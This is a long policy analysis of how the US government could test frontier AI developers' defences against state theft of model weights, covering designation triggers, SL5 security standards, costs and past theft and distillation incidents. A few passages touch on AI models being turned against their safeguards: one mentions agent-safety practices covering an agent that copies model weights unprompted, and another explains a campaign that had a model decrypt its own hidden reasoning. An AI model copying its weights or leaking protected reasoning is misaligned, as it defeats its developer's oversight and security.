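Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls the White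 House described are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They concern what a model might do by itself, and the announced milestones do not include a simulated theft by a state.

On 16 October, the NSA joined CISA and the standards agency NIST in publishing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices deal with incidents in which the AI system is the source of the harm, not the target. They cover an agent that copies model weights without being told to, but their central definition excludes actions that an adversary instructed. They also call for drills and independent auditors, and a developer could extend both to cover theft by people.

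Congress has several proposals before it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with transparency duties, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to give government action on frontier models a clearer legal basis. These descriptions do not mention a state-grade attack on a developer's defences. Democrats won both houses in November, and many promised to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

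### Making the designation start a test

The government could keep the NSA's designation and attach a test of the developer's defences to it, but several parts of the procedure would have to change.

| Part of the procedure | Executive Order 14409 | Version for state-grade testing |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for designation | A model's cyber ability | Any ability, or any intelligence about foreign plans, that makes the weights a likely target |
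| Timing | Access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A decision while the model is still in development |
| Notice | Agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Prompt, confidential notice to the developer |
| Object of the test | The model | The company's networks, buildings, staff and suppliers |
| Legal basis | Voluntary cooperation | Written consent, or a statute if the test is compulsory |
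| Money | Existing appropriations | A budget for the red team |
| Follow-up | Release to trusted partners | Deadlines for repairs and a second attack |

The grounds for designation matter most. Under the order, the NSA measures hacking ability, so a model that could automate AI research but was only average at hacking might not be designated. The agency's main advantage is its knowledge of foreign intentions, but the order doesn't make such intelligence a ground for designation. A security trigger could let the Director act on evidence that a foreign service was preparing to steal a model, regardless of the model's hacking score.

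Consent is also more complicated for an attack on a company than for a test of its model. A developer can let testers into its own offices, but other companies may own the data centre or supply the computers. They would have to agree too, or the test would leave out places where a thief could get in.

The agreement would also need a rule about what the NSA may do with its findings. The agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If its red team broke into a developer's systems through an unknown flaw in widely used software, other parts of the agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it abroad. The developer would then remain exposed to a flaw that its testers knew about. Requiring the agency to report all its findings to the developer within a fixed time would prevent this, or at least make it harder.

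### Other kinds of designation

*After Mythos*, a 2026 playbook by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence track observable signs that frontier AI capabilities are nearing thresholds of national-security concern. Each sign would have a response agreed in advance. The playbook's examples are stronger export controls and more investment in automated defence, but a state-grade test could also be one of the responses.

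Rosen and Covino also recommend that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, offering voluntary threat detection and analysis. The red teaming they recommend would take place on federal networks. Their playbook therefore includes an early trigger and a relationship with the developers, but links neither to a test of the developers' defences.

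Existing legal labels are less suitable as triggers. Naming AI developers critical infrastructure would put them in the same category as hospitals, banks and utilities. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools and services easier for critical infrastructure operators to get, but it does not require any operator to admit a red team. The label also applies to a whole company or industry, so it is little help in determining when a particular set of weights becomes dangerous.

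Another possibility is to treat a model as a national-security system, a legal category for computer systems that agencies or their contractors use in intelligence, military command and similar work. The order prioritises the cyber defence of these systems. A copy of a model on a classified military network might qualify, but the developer's own training cluster, which holds the original weights, generally would not unless it was doing that work for the government.

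The US government has already used export controls to designate two models suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from all users. Commerce lifted the last controls on Fable on 30 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

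The law also fit poorly. As Harvard Law Review explains, the control category that would have covered model weights belonged to the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. Like the licences under that rule, the controls on Anthropic restricted the developer but not anyone who stole the weights.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" shows how such a label can go wrong. DiMolfetta reports that the Pentagon imposed it after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. A designation meant to protect a company's weights would need to be clearly separate from such disputes, because the red team would have inside access to the company.

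*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would replace case-by-case decisions with a published scale. It asks defence, intelligence, health and other agencies to define, within six months, hazard levels for AI like those the US government already uses for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Each level would require specified safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies would check them. The proposal does not order state-grade attacks, though a high hazard level could be used to trigger one.

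### Planning around a secret threshold

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold. That uncertainty leaves them less time to prepare for security testing. If a company learns of a designation only after training, it can't order tamper-resistant hardware two years ahead.

De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review its model. She cites export controls as a precedent, since officials have long published limits on encryption strength and computer performance while keeping their methods of assessment secret. AI developers could likewise face a public threshold, based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. Paperwork and hardware orders could begin when a model crosses the threshold, and the attack could begin after the NSA makes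 its finding.

The present framework may be less opaque to developers than to everyone else, because they can ask about a model during development and the White House has said that those who need the criteria will get them. But Hickok points out that staff without security clearances may still not know the threshold, possibly including the engineers who would have to prepare the defences. One benefit of secrecy is that a company that doesn't know exactly where the threshold is can't deliberately stop just short of it.

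### Checking the agency's decisions

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". According to Breaking Defense, he adds that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. Hickok extends the complaint to the public, because the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives its auditors no role. Smaller companies and researchers cannot tell whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware fears that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's experience makes that fear credible.

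The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies the problem as the NSA Director both setting the standard and judging models by it. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The assessment would add delay, which matters more for a security trigger than for an ordinary review, so it might be better for the centres to check the benchmark beforehand and audit a sample of decisions later.

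De Mooy wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal and annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed. All three seem compatible with security testing, provided that an appeal doesn't stop preparations. Her demand for prompt public notice whenever a review leads to restrictions is harder to apply, because naming a company whose defences the NSA was about to test would reveal much more than annual totals would. Foreign services would learn that the company's weights were valuable and that its weaknesses might still be unfixed.

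### Models that stay inside the company

Executive Order 14409 ties its timeline to a model's release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that this leaves out the models most worth stealing. Its *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best models in use inside the leading companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. With that gap, a review that opened 30 days before release would begin after employees had been using the model for about a month.

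Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the Institute says the government cannot see its work. The Institute considers theft of an undisclosed model especially dangerous because the thief would have better hacking tools than the government and companies defending American networks.

The order does allow developers to ask about models under development, as the Institute acknowledges. It is unclear whether this includes government testing, or at what stage. The Institute offers three remedies:

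- Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to cover a model as soon as it matches or exceeds the company's previous best on the classified benchmark.
- The President could require leading companies to give the government access at that point.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including benchmark scores, the computing power in use, and vulnerabilities in the models and infrastructure.

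These remedies would make designation happen earlier, but they mainly give the government knowledge of the models. Only the reports on infrastructure vulnerabilities concern the defences. A company can report only the weaknesses it has found, and the reports would also be valuable to a thief.

The Institute's trigger works better for disclosure than for a full attack, because a company might beat its own previous best several times a year and a red team could not begin a new OC5-level exercise each time. The government could order the full test when a company's first model nears the covered threshold, then use later disclosures to decide when to check the defences again. Rosen and Covino would fill the same gap through negotiated agreements for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate internal models. Either approach would provide an earlier trigger than release,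 provided companies reported their results honestly and promptly.

### Developers that decline

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary programme could leave gaps if major developers refuse to join. Events in June suggest that refusing may be difficult. Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July report that the administration had approved a wider launch, and calls the result a licensing system in effect. From the other side of American politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

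That pressure works because companies want to release their models. It is weaker against a developer that keeps its best model for internal research, though such a developer most needs an early security test. A company under pressure may also grant access without cooperating much. It could let officials query a model but restrict a red team to a few unimportant systems, so the government would learn little about the company's defences.

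The government's actions can also interrupt access. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. An agency that must judge a model's value to foreign spies needs access that continues during a dispute between the company and another department.

A compulsory test would need a stronger legal basis. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing scheme without a new law or existing statutory authority, which the order does not invoke. An order to admit government attackers to private buildings and networks would probably face the same difficulty. Until Congress acts, the NSA could offer a voluntary test and promise that its findings would not be used to delay a release or punish the company. Developers that expect to face state attackers have some reason to accept, since no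 commercial red team can fully simulate a state operation.

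## Testing on a fixed date, without waiting for a threshold

The government and the developers would agree on a day for nation-state-grade security testing to begin, whatever the models could do by then. Testing would therefore not depend on anyone noticing that a model had become dangerous. None of the main proposals for early action sets such a date. Some set a target date for security without requiring a test, and others propose regular tests without saying when they should start. All of them, however, call for the slowest work to begin years before anyone can know whether a particular model needs it.

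### The case for starting now

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible US national project to build AI far more capable than people, argues that "security can't be bolted on later". Essential infrastructure takes years to build, and chips can't be redesigned quickly. A company or government may decide to spend more once AI crosses a threshold, but extra money can speed up this work only so much.

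Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that hardware resistant to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work began in January 2027, it would finish between July 2028 and January 2031, at least four months after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Waiting until March 2028 to start would delay completion to between September 2029 and March 2032.

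The SL5 Task Force's organisers are no more optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that without a special effort, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5. The Task Force's leader, Thiergart (2025), estimated in her talk *Security* that the work was already "about three years late", though she thought it could still make attacks much more expensive.

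Companies also have weak incentives to start on their own. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national programme, points out that a developer bears only part of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may also fall behind. A common date would reduce that disadvantage, because competitors would have to start spending at about the same time.

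### The SL5 Task Force's schedule

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets a target of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with activation within six months of a decision. The Institute's project page lists three to six months for activation, and its staff page *Lisa Thiergart* lists one to three months. These are all goals, and the Task Force is still building prototypes that could show whether any of them is realistic.

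The table lists the main slow items in the draft, which leaves most other SL5 controls to later versions.

| Slow item | What the draft requires | Where government might help |
|---|---|---|
| Secure facilities | Sealed rooms based on US intelligence agencies' building rules, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks and interlocking doors | Approving the finished rooms; the draft lets a company certify its own |
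| AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models | Memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips, and protection against physical tampering | No specific help proposed for these security features |
| Staff vetting | Five levels of access, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each level | Classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers |
| Supply chains | Inventories of suppliers, security terms that bind subcontractors, and inspections for tampering | Access to the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme for some components |
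| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers | Access to encryption devices certified by the NSA for government use |

Chipmakers must include security features before they send a design for manufacture, so a developer has to ask for those features years before it buys the chips. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a protected area of the host computer's processor to isolate memory, and that commercial security designs generally ignored physical attacks. If a developer doesn't discover these gaps until its model crosses a threshold, it can buy only the chips already on sale.

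The draft raises the need for government help most clearly on staff vetting. Companies can ask employees to complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a leading state. In her talk, Thiergart said that the government's own clearance process was too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Handing vetting to the government would therefore allow more thorough checks but take too long, unless Congress or the agencies also designed a faster process.

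The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, likewise recommends direct government help with security design, personnel screening and monitoring. In a submission to the government, IFP (2025) argues that existing federal standards do not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers.

The draft does not require a test attack by a state-grade team. It builds on a catalogue of controls from the standards agency NIST, one of which calls for testing whether someone could smuggle data out. Each company may decide how often to run this test, and using its own staff could satisfy the wording.

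### A date for preparation and a decision to activate

The Task Force's plan replaces a single trigger with two. The first is the date, so companies start the slow work now. The second is a later decision about whether a model is valuable enough to justify working under SL5, which could still depend on an evaluation result, research automation or intelligence about a foreign plot.

This division greatly shortens the warning the later trigger must give. Suppose construction and hardware take 36 months, activation takes six, and testing and repairs take another four. The figures for construction, testing and repairs are illustrative.

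- If all the work waits for the trigger, *P* = 36 + 6 + 4 = 46 months.
- If the construction and hardware are ready beforehand, *P* = 6 + 4 = 10 months.

Ten months may still be too long, but a government could test parts of the system before activation. A red team could attack a prototype while the design is still easy to change, then test again when the company moves its work in. The second test matters because spies can exploit tired guards and careless engineers, and the first test would not cover them.

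A company that prepares for SL5 may still not activate it. The draft leaves that decision to the developer, and a developer in a close race has a strong reason to delay. Someone would still need to settle what triggers activation and whether the company alone should decide. The early date makes a late decision less damaging, because the company has already done the work that takes longest.

### Nevo's national sprint

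Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of model weights, wants the US government to coordinate and pay for much of the preparation over two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead the programme. Other agencies would have more specific jobs:

- The NSA and CISA would give developers better methods of auditing their software, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and prove mathematically that critical programs behave as intended.
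- The Commerce Department would map supply chains from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes on which someone might tamper with equipment.
- CISA would work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency on screening staff. Nevo acknowledges that this might need exceptions to employment law, and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.
- The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would build small secure data centres, then lead construction of full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the large centres, and private partners would help to run them.
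- The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter.

The small data centres would run finished models but not do their main training. Nevo suggests that they could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical only after training. A developer that learned this late, from an evaluation, could move the weights to a building that already existed. But the move would protect the weights only if the developer also found and deleted the copies elsewhere, and if no one had already stolen one.

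The quarterly exercises come closest to state-grade testing on a fixed schedule. The teams would use much the same methods as an OC5-level test, and the company would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. However, Nevo does not define "strategically important", so the government would still need a threshold or a list to choose its targets. The programme is also a policy proposal that no agency has a duty to carry out.

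A fixed three-month interval suits software fixes better than hardware replacements. Engineers could patch software and have it attacked again at the next exercise, whereas a hardware replacement that took 18 months would span six exercises. Testers would learn little from attacking the same known weakness each time, so they would need to change their targets or test temporary protections.

### Resident inspectors and continuous attacks

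Regular exercises still leave gaps, during which a company may open a data centre or change who can access its weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or near-continuous government testing may be more useful than occasional exercises. They cite the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident-inspector programme, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every site with an operating reactor, in addition to inspectors who visit periodically.

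A resident inspector who works at a developer every day could notice a risky change before the company puts it into use. But guards and engineers soon learn who the inspector is, which makes the inspector a poor stand-in for an unknown intruder. Two resident inspectors also could not reproduce an OC5 operation. It might therefore be sensible to have resident inspectors follow changes and check repairs, and have separate teams mount unannounced attacks.

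Gekker and colleagues also propose "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together during a simulated attack. Defenders see which techniques work and can try a response immediately, which should speed up repairs. Purple-teaming cannot show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack without help, so it works best alongside secret tests.

Permanent testing can become routine. Companies may learn to satisfy the testers without improving their security, and testers may grow too close to the companies. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating assessors, giving the government power to spot-check companies, and studying whether companies that score well suffer fewer security incidents. Until someone does that research, frequent testing could give false confidence. None of these proposals places a duty on developers.

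### Cost and lost research speed

The strongest objection to an early date is that companies or taxpayers would have to pay for secure data centres, and researchers would have to change how they work, to prevent a theft that may be years away or never happen. Thiergart warned that dividing information among staff, as intelligence agencies do, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubted that leading engineers would move to data centres in the desert, and did not know whether companies could keep serving models to users under SL5.

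The draft standard shows where some of the delay would come from. It bars researchers from writing and running code interactively on the isolated systems that hold the weights, so they must first test and approve programs elsewhere. Large data transfers between these systems must use encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

Limits on outgoing data could slow automated research too. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the company wants copying them through the permitted connection to take at least a year:

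(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8) / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 0.5 megabits per second

At four bytes of text per token, this allows about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 300 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. A company with thousands of research agents would soon reach the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest remedies such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or combining results inside the protected system. These changes might preserve most of the research, but engineers would have to redesign their tools.

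Nevo responds that the government should pay for "optionality", meaning the ability to raise security quickly without using every measure at once. Building a secure data centre does not have to slow researchers who continue to work elsewhere. This is a good reply to the objection about preparation, but it works less well for testing, because a realistic attack on today's systems can disrupt current research even if the SL5 measures are not in use.

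Prototypes can reduce that disruption and replace guesses about productivity with measurements. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated recruitment page from a research training programme, describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers and to measure how productive researchers are on a network with no outside connection. The objection would weaken considerably if researchers lost only a little speed, but a loss of half would give companies good reason to delay activation, though they might still want the building ready.

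Governments could also share the cost. Thiergart suggests linking cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to a company's security level, and IFP would attach security requirements to federal help for AI infrastructure. Either approach could bring security into decisions about a data centre before construction starts, but wouldn't by itself require testing the finished building with a state-grade attack.

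### Small developers

A date that applied to every AI developer would burden the smallest most, such as the companies with fewer than 30 employees that Painter describes. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest level of clearance in each secure area at all times. Staffing one area around the clock would take 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. A company of 30 would need almost a third of its staff for this alone.

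Gekker and colleagues want assessments that scale to different kinds of organisation, with more depth for the most sensitive or capable systems. A small company might receive a short review of its access controls, while a leading developer might be tested by a government team. But they insist that being small should not excuse weak testing of a high-risk system. A small team could produce weights that a state badly wants.

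The date therefore can't determine which companies to test. A government could begin with companies above a set level of spending or compute, then add a smaller company if its models or research methods raised concerns. This would bring back a threshold, but a fairly simple one, used only to choose companies for a schedule that already exists. A small developer could also rent space in a shared secure data centre, though it would still have to vet its own staff and protect its research ideas.

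### Private secrets in government hands

Early testing exposes a company's secrets before anyone has established that its weights face an exceptional threat. The testers might learn how the company trains its models, which suppliers it uses and where its defences are weakest. Continuous testing would expose more, because government staff would see new work as it developed. A company might reasonably worry that a contractor could leak those secrets to a competitor, or that a spy in the government could pass them to a foreign state.

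Gekker and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which different people receive different amounts of detail. For example, the testing team might need the network design to plan an attack, while its supervisors need only the severity of each finding and the deadline for repairs. Rotating assessors helps keep them independent, but it makes disclosure harder to manage because each replacement adds another person who knows how to get in. Keeping technical records at the company and limiting what testers take away would help, but departing testers would still remember what they learned.

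These risks are a reason to start by testing prototypes and individual components. Testers could learn a good deal about chips, buildings and network equipment without access to the company's best research or its valuable weights.

### What an early test can teach

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps adopting some SL4 measures. She relied on her own assessment because companies do not publish their levels. Some may have improved since then.

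A full OC5-level attack on a company at those levels would not be worthwhile, but smaller tests could inform what the company builds next. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a leading state, how much shielding each rack of computers needs, or whether a company should isolate its most sensitive machines by rack, room or building. Government attackers could try to break prototypes of each design. If they got through the encrypted links, a developer would learn, before paying for three sites, that it needed to keep its most valuable work at one site.

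Chips can also be tested early. The draft calls for checks on a sample of accelerators before a company accepts delivery, including whether the host computer can read protected memory. Nevo proposes specialised government test sites for attacks on AI hardware. Testing engineering samples there before the manufacturer finalises the design would be even more useful, because the manufacturer could correct a flaw in all later chips.

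The testers need practice as well. The Task Force plans to develop methods and infrastructure for red teaming at the SL5 level, and its prototype would give teams somewhere to try them. The testers could learn how long an attack takes, which permissions they forgot to request and what knowledge of AI systems they lack. A successful defence of the prototype would give a working company a tested design to copy, but it would not prove that the company was secure, since the prototype has fewer staff, visitors and connections to attack.

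## When model weights become worth stealing

People who want stronger security disagree about when a model's weights become valuable enough to be a top target for spies. That threshold is high because the weights must be worth more than anything else those spies could steal, such as another country's war plans.

### Four answers

A common view is that weights become worth stealing when the model would help a state make weapons or attack networks, and most developers' capability thresholds follow the same idea. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argues that advanced models increasingly look like weapons, and that this is a better reason than unfair competition to worry about China having the best ones. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of how well models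 can write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. An intelligence service would have had good reason to want either model, so by this standard weights probably became worth stealing in 2026.

Others would say that weights become worth stealing once a model can speed up AI research, the case Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind for the SL5 draft. That point had probably not arrived by September 2026, when Anthropic had still not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Besides weights, the draft lists as targets the research and software that would help a rival develop a comparable model, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use for distillation.

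A third answer comes from comparing the cost of stealing a model with the cost of training one. By RAND's figures, an OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, and GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train. In 2023, a thief with at least a 13% chance of success would therefore have expected to gain more than the operation cost. An OC5 operation, which costs up to $1 billion, would have lost money at that upper limit even if it was certain to succeed.

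Whether weights are worth stealing depends on which costs the thief avoids. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Someone who steals finished weights also avoids paying for the failed experiments, but doesn't save the full hardware cost, because hardware serves many models and the thief still needs some of it.

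A model's training cost alone is a poor guide to when a state would make stealing it a top priority. Governments don't usually choose their most important intelligence targets to save a company money, and a country that can't get enough chips can't train the model no matter how much it spends.

Some people think the weights are already worth stealing. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, by Alper for Reuters, describes letters that US congressman Ro Khanna sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in autumn 2026. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned that the theft of one advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead over China. He asked the companies about their protections and any known theft attempts, but did not ask them to undergo a test attack.

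### What the thief gains

All four answers depend on what a thief could do with the stolen model that would be impossible without it. The gain depends on the capability obtained, the months of lead it removes and the computers available to run it. A simple formula combines them:

*G* ≈ *a* × *u* × (*L* − *s*)

Here *a* is the added value of using the model fully for a month instead of the thief's best alternative. *u* is the share of full use that the thief's computers allow, *L* is how many months it would take the thief to get an equally good model some other way, and *s* is how many months it takes to get the stolen copy working. With a four-month lead, one month of preparation and enough computers for full use, the thief gets three months of full use.

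Hacking needs relatively little computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, $1 million would buy nearly 12,000 attempts. A thief would pay for the computing instead of the developer's advertised price, so these figures are only a rough guide to a thief's costs.

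Automated research needs much more compute. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. For a thief with only DeepSeek's computers, *u* would be at most one-eighth, and three months of use would amount to about 11 days at OpenAI's scale. A government could raise *u* by combining several companies' computers.

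Chips are scarce in China, though. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. The shortage limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, but it also makes theft more attractive, because a company with 8% of the chips it needs may be unable to train an equivalent model itself.

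Some benefits of stealing a model also last longer than the lead it provides. If spies use a stolen model to break into a hundred networks in three months, they may still have access to those networks when the model is out of date. A short lead could therefore justify stealing a model for cyber operations more easily than stealing one for commercial use.

### How soon the advantage disappears

Nobody needs to steal a model once there is an equally good open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore roughly limits how long a stolen model stays ahead.

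Epoch AI measured this lag with an index that combines results from many tests of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. The method favors open-weight models because it counts a model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of repeated statistical comparisons. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

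For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in the comparison. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November 2025. By score alone, it was therefore at least five months behind the frontier.

For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the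 newer GLM-5.3.

Freely available models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that one such model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. A state has little reason to steal a private model that can do no more.

A state would most want the strongest unreleased models, and the average lag of open-weight models could be badly wrong for those. Epoch AI's general index includes only models with enough public test results, and leading developers sometimes keep their best models back. The America First Policy Institute's estimate of a two-month gap between internal and public models gives a rough correction. If a thief copied a model on its first day of internal use, and open-weight developers took four months to match its public release, the copy would stay ahead for about six months.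 The real lag may be longer for released models too. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests.

An average is also a poor guide to how long it takes to match a sudden advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, while GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest private American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which The Decoder reports beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. If matching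 Mythos took a year, a thief who copied it at the start of that year would gain far more than the average suggests.

The open-weight lag could instead overstate how many months a state would save by stealing an American model, if the state's own companies had a strong private one. If open-weight developers stopped publishing their best work, outsiders would fall further behind, but a government with access to its own country's models might not.

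Meanwhile, frontier models keep improving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine a roughly threefold annual gain from better algorithms with roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute, which gives about fifteenfold growth in effective compute a year, or 2.5-fold in four months. A state that wanted to stay at the frontier by theft would have to keep stealing, so a developer that loses one set of weights still has good reason to repair its defences.

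### What thieves have taken so far

By December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case in which a state had stolen a frontier developer's private weights. Alper writes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. The better-documented incidents involved other valuable things.

| Case | What was taken or sought | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of AI designs from an internal discussion forum | None reported |
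| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents about its AI chips and data centres | None reported |
| American developers' models, 2026 | Large numbers of model outputs, and records of hidden reasoning | None |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customer data and files | Some partly built models; no report of frontier weights |

*The New York Times* reported the OpenAI intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. A hacker had read employees' discussions in the company's internal messaging system but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public record of such intrusions therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

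Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents to a personal account over about a year while secretly involved with technology companies in China. According to US prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The documents described the hardware and software Google used to train and run large models. They could have helped a competitor build its own computing system, but would not have given it a finished model.

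The 2026 allegations concerned distillation of competitors' models. In July, AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) reported a senior official's claim that Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

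Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains how one campaign worked. OpenAI's models record their reasoning, which the company encrypts before sending it to the customer's software. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly during a surge on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the campaign by 28 July. Not all the attempts succeeded, and nobody broke the encryption or got into a database. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to it in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

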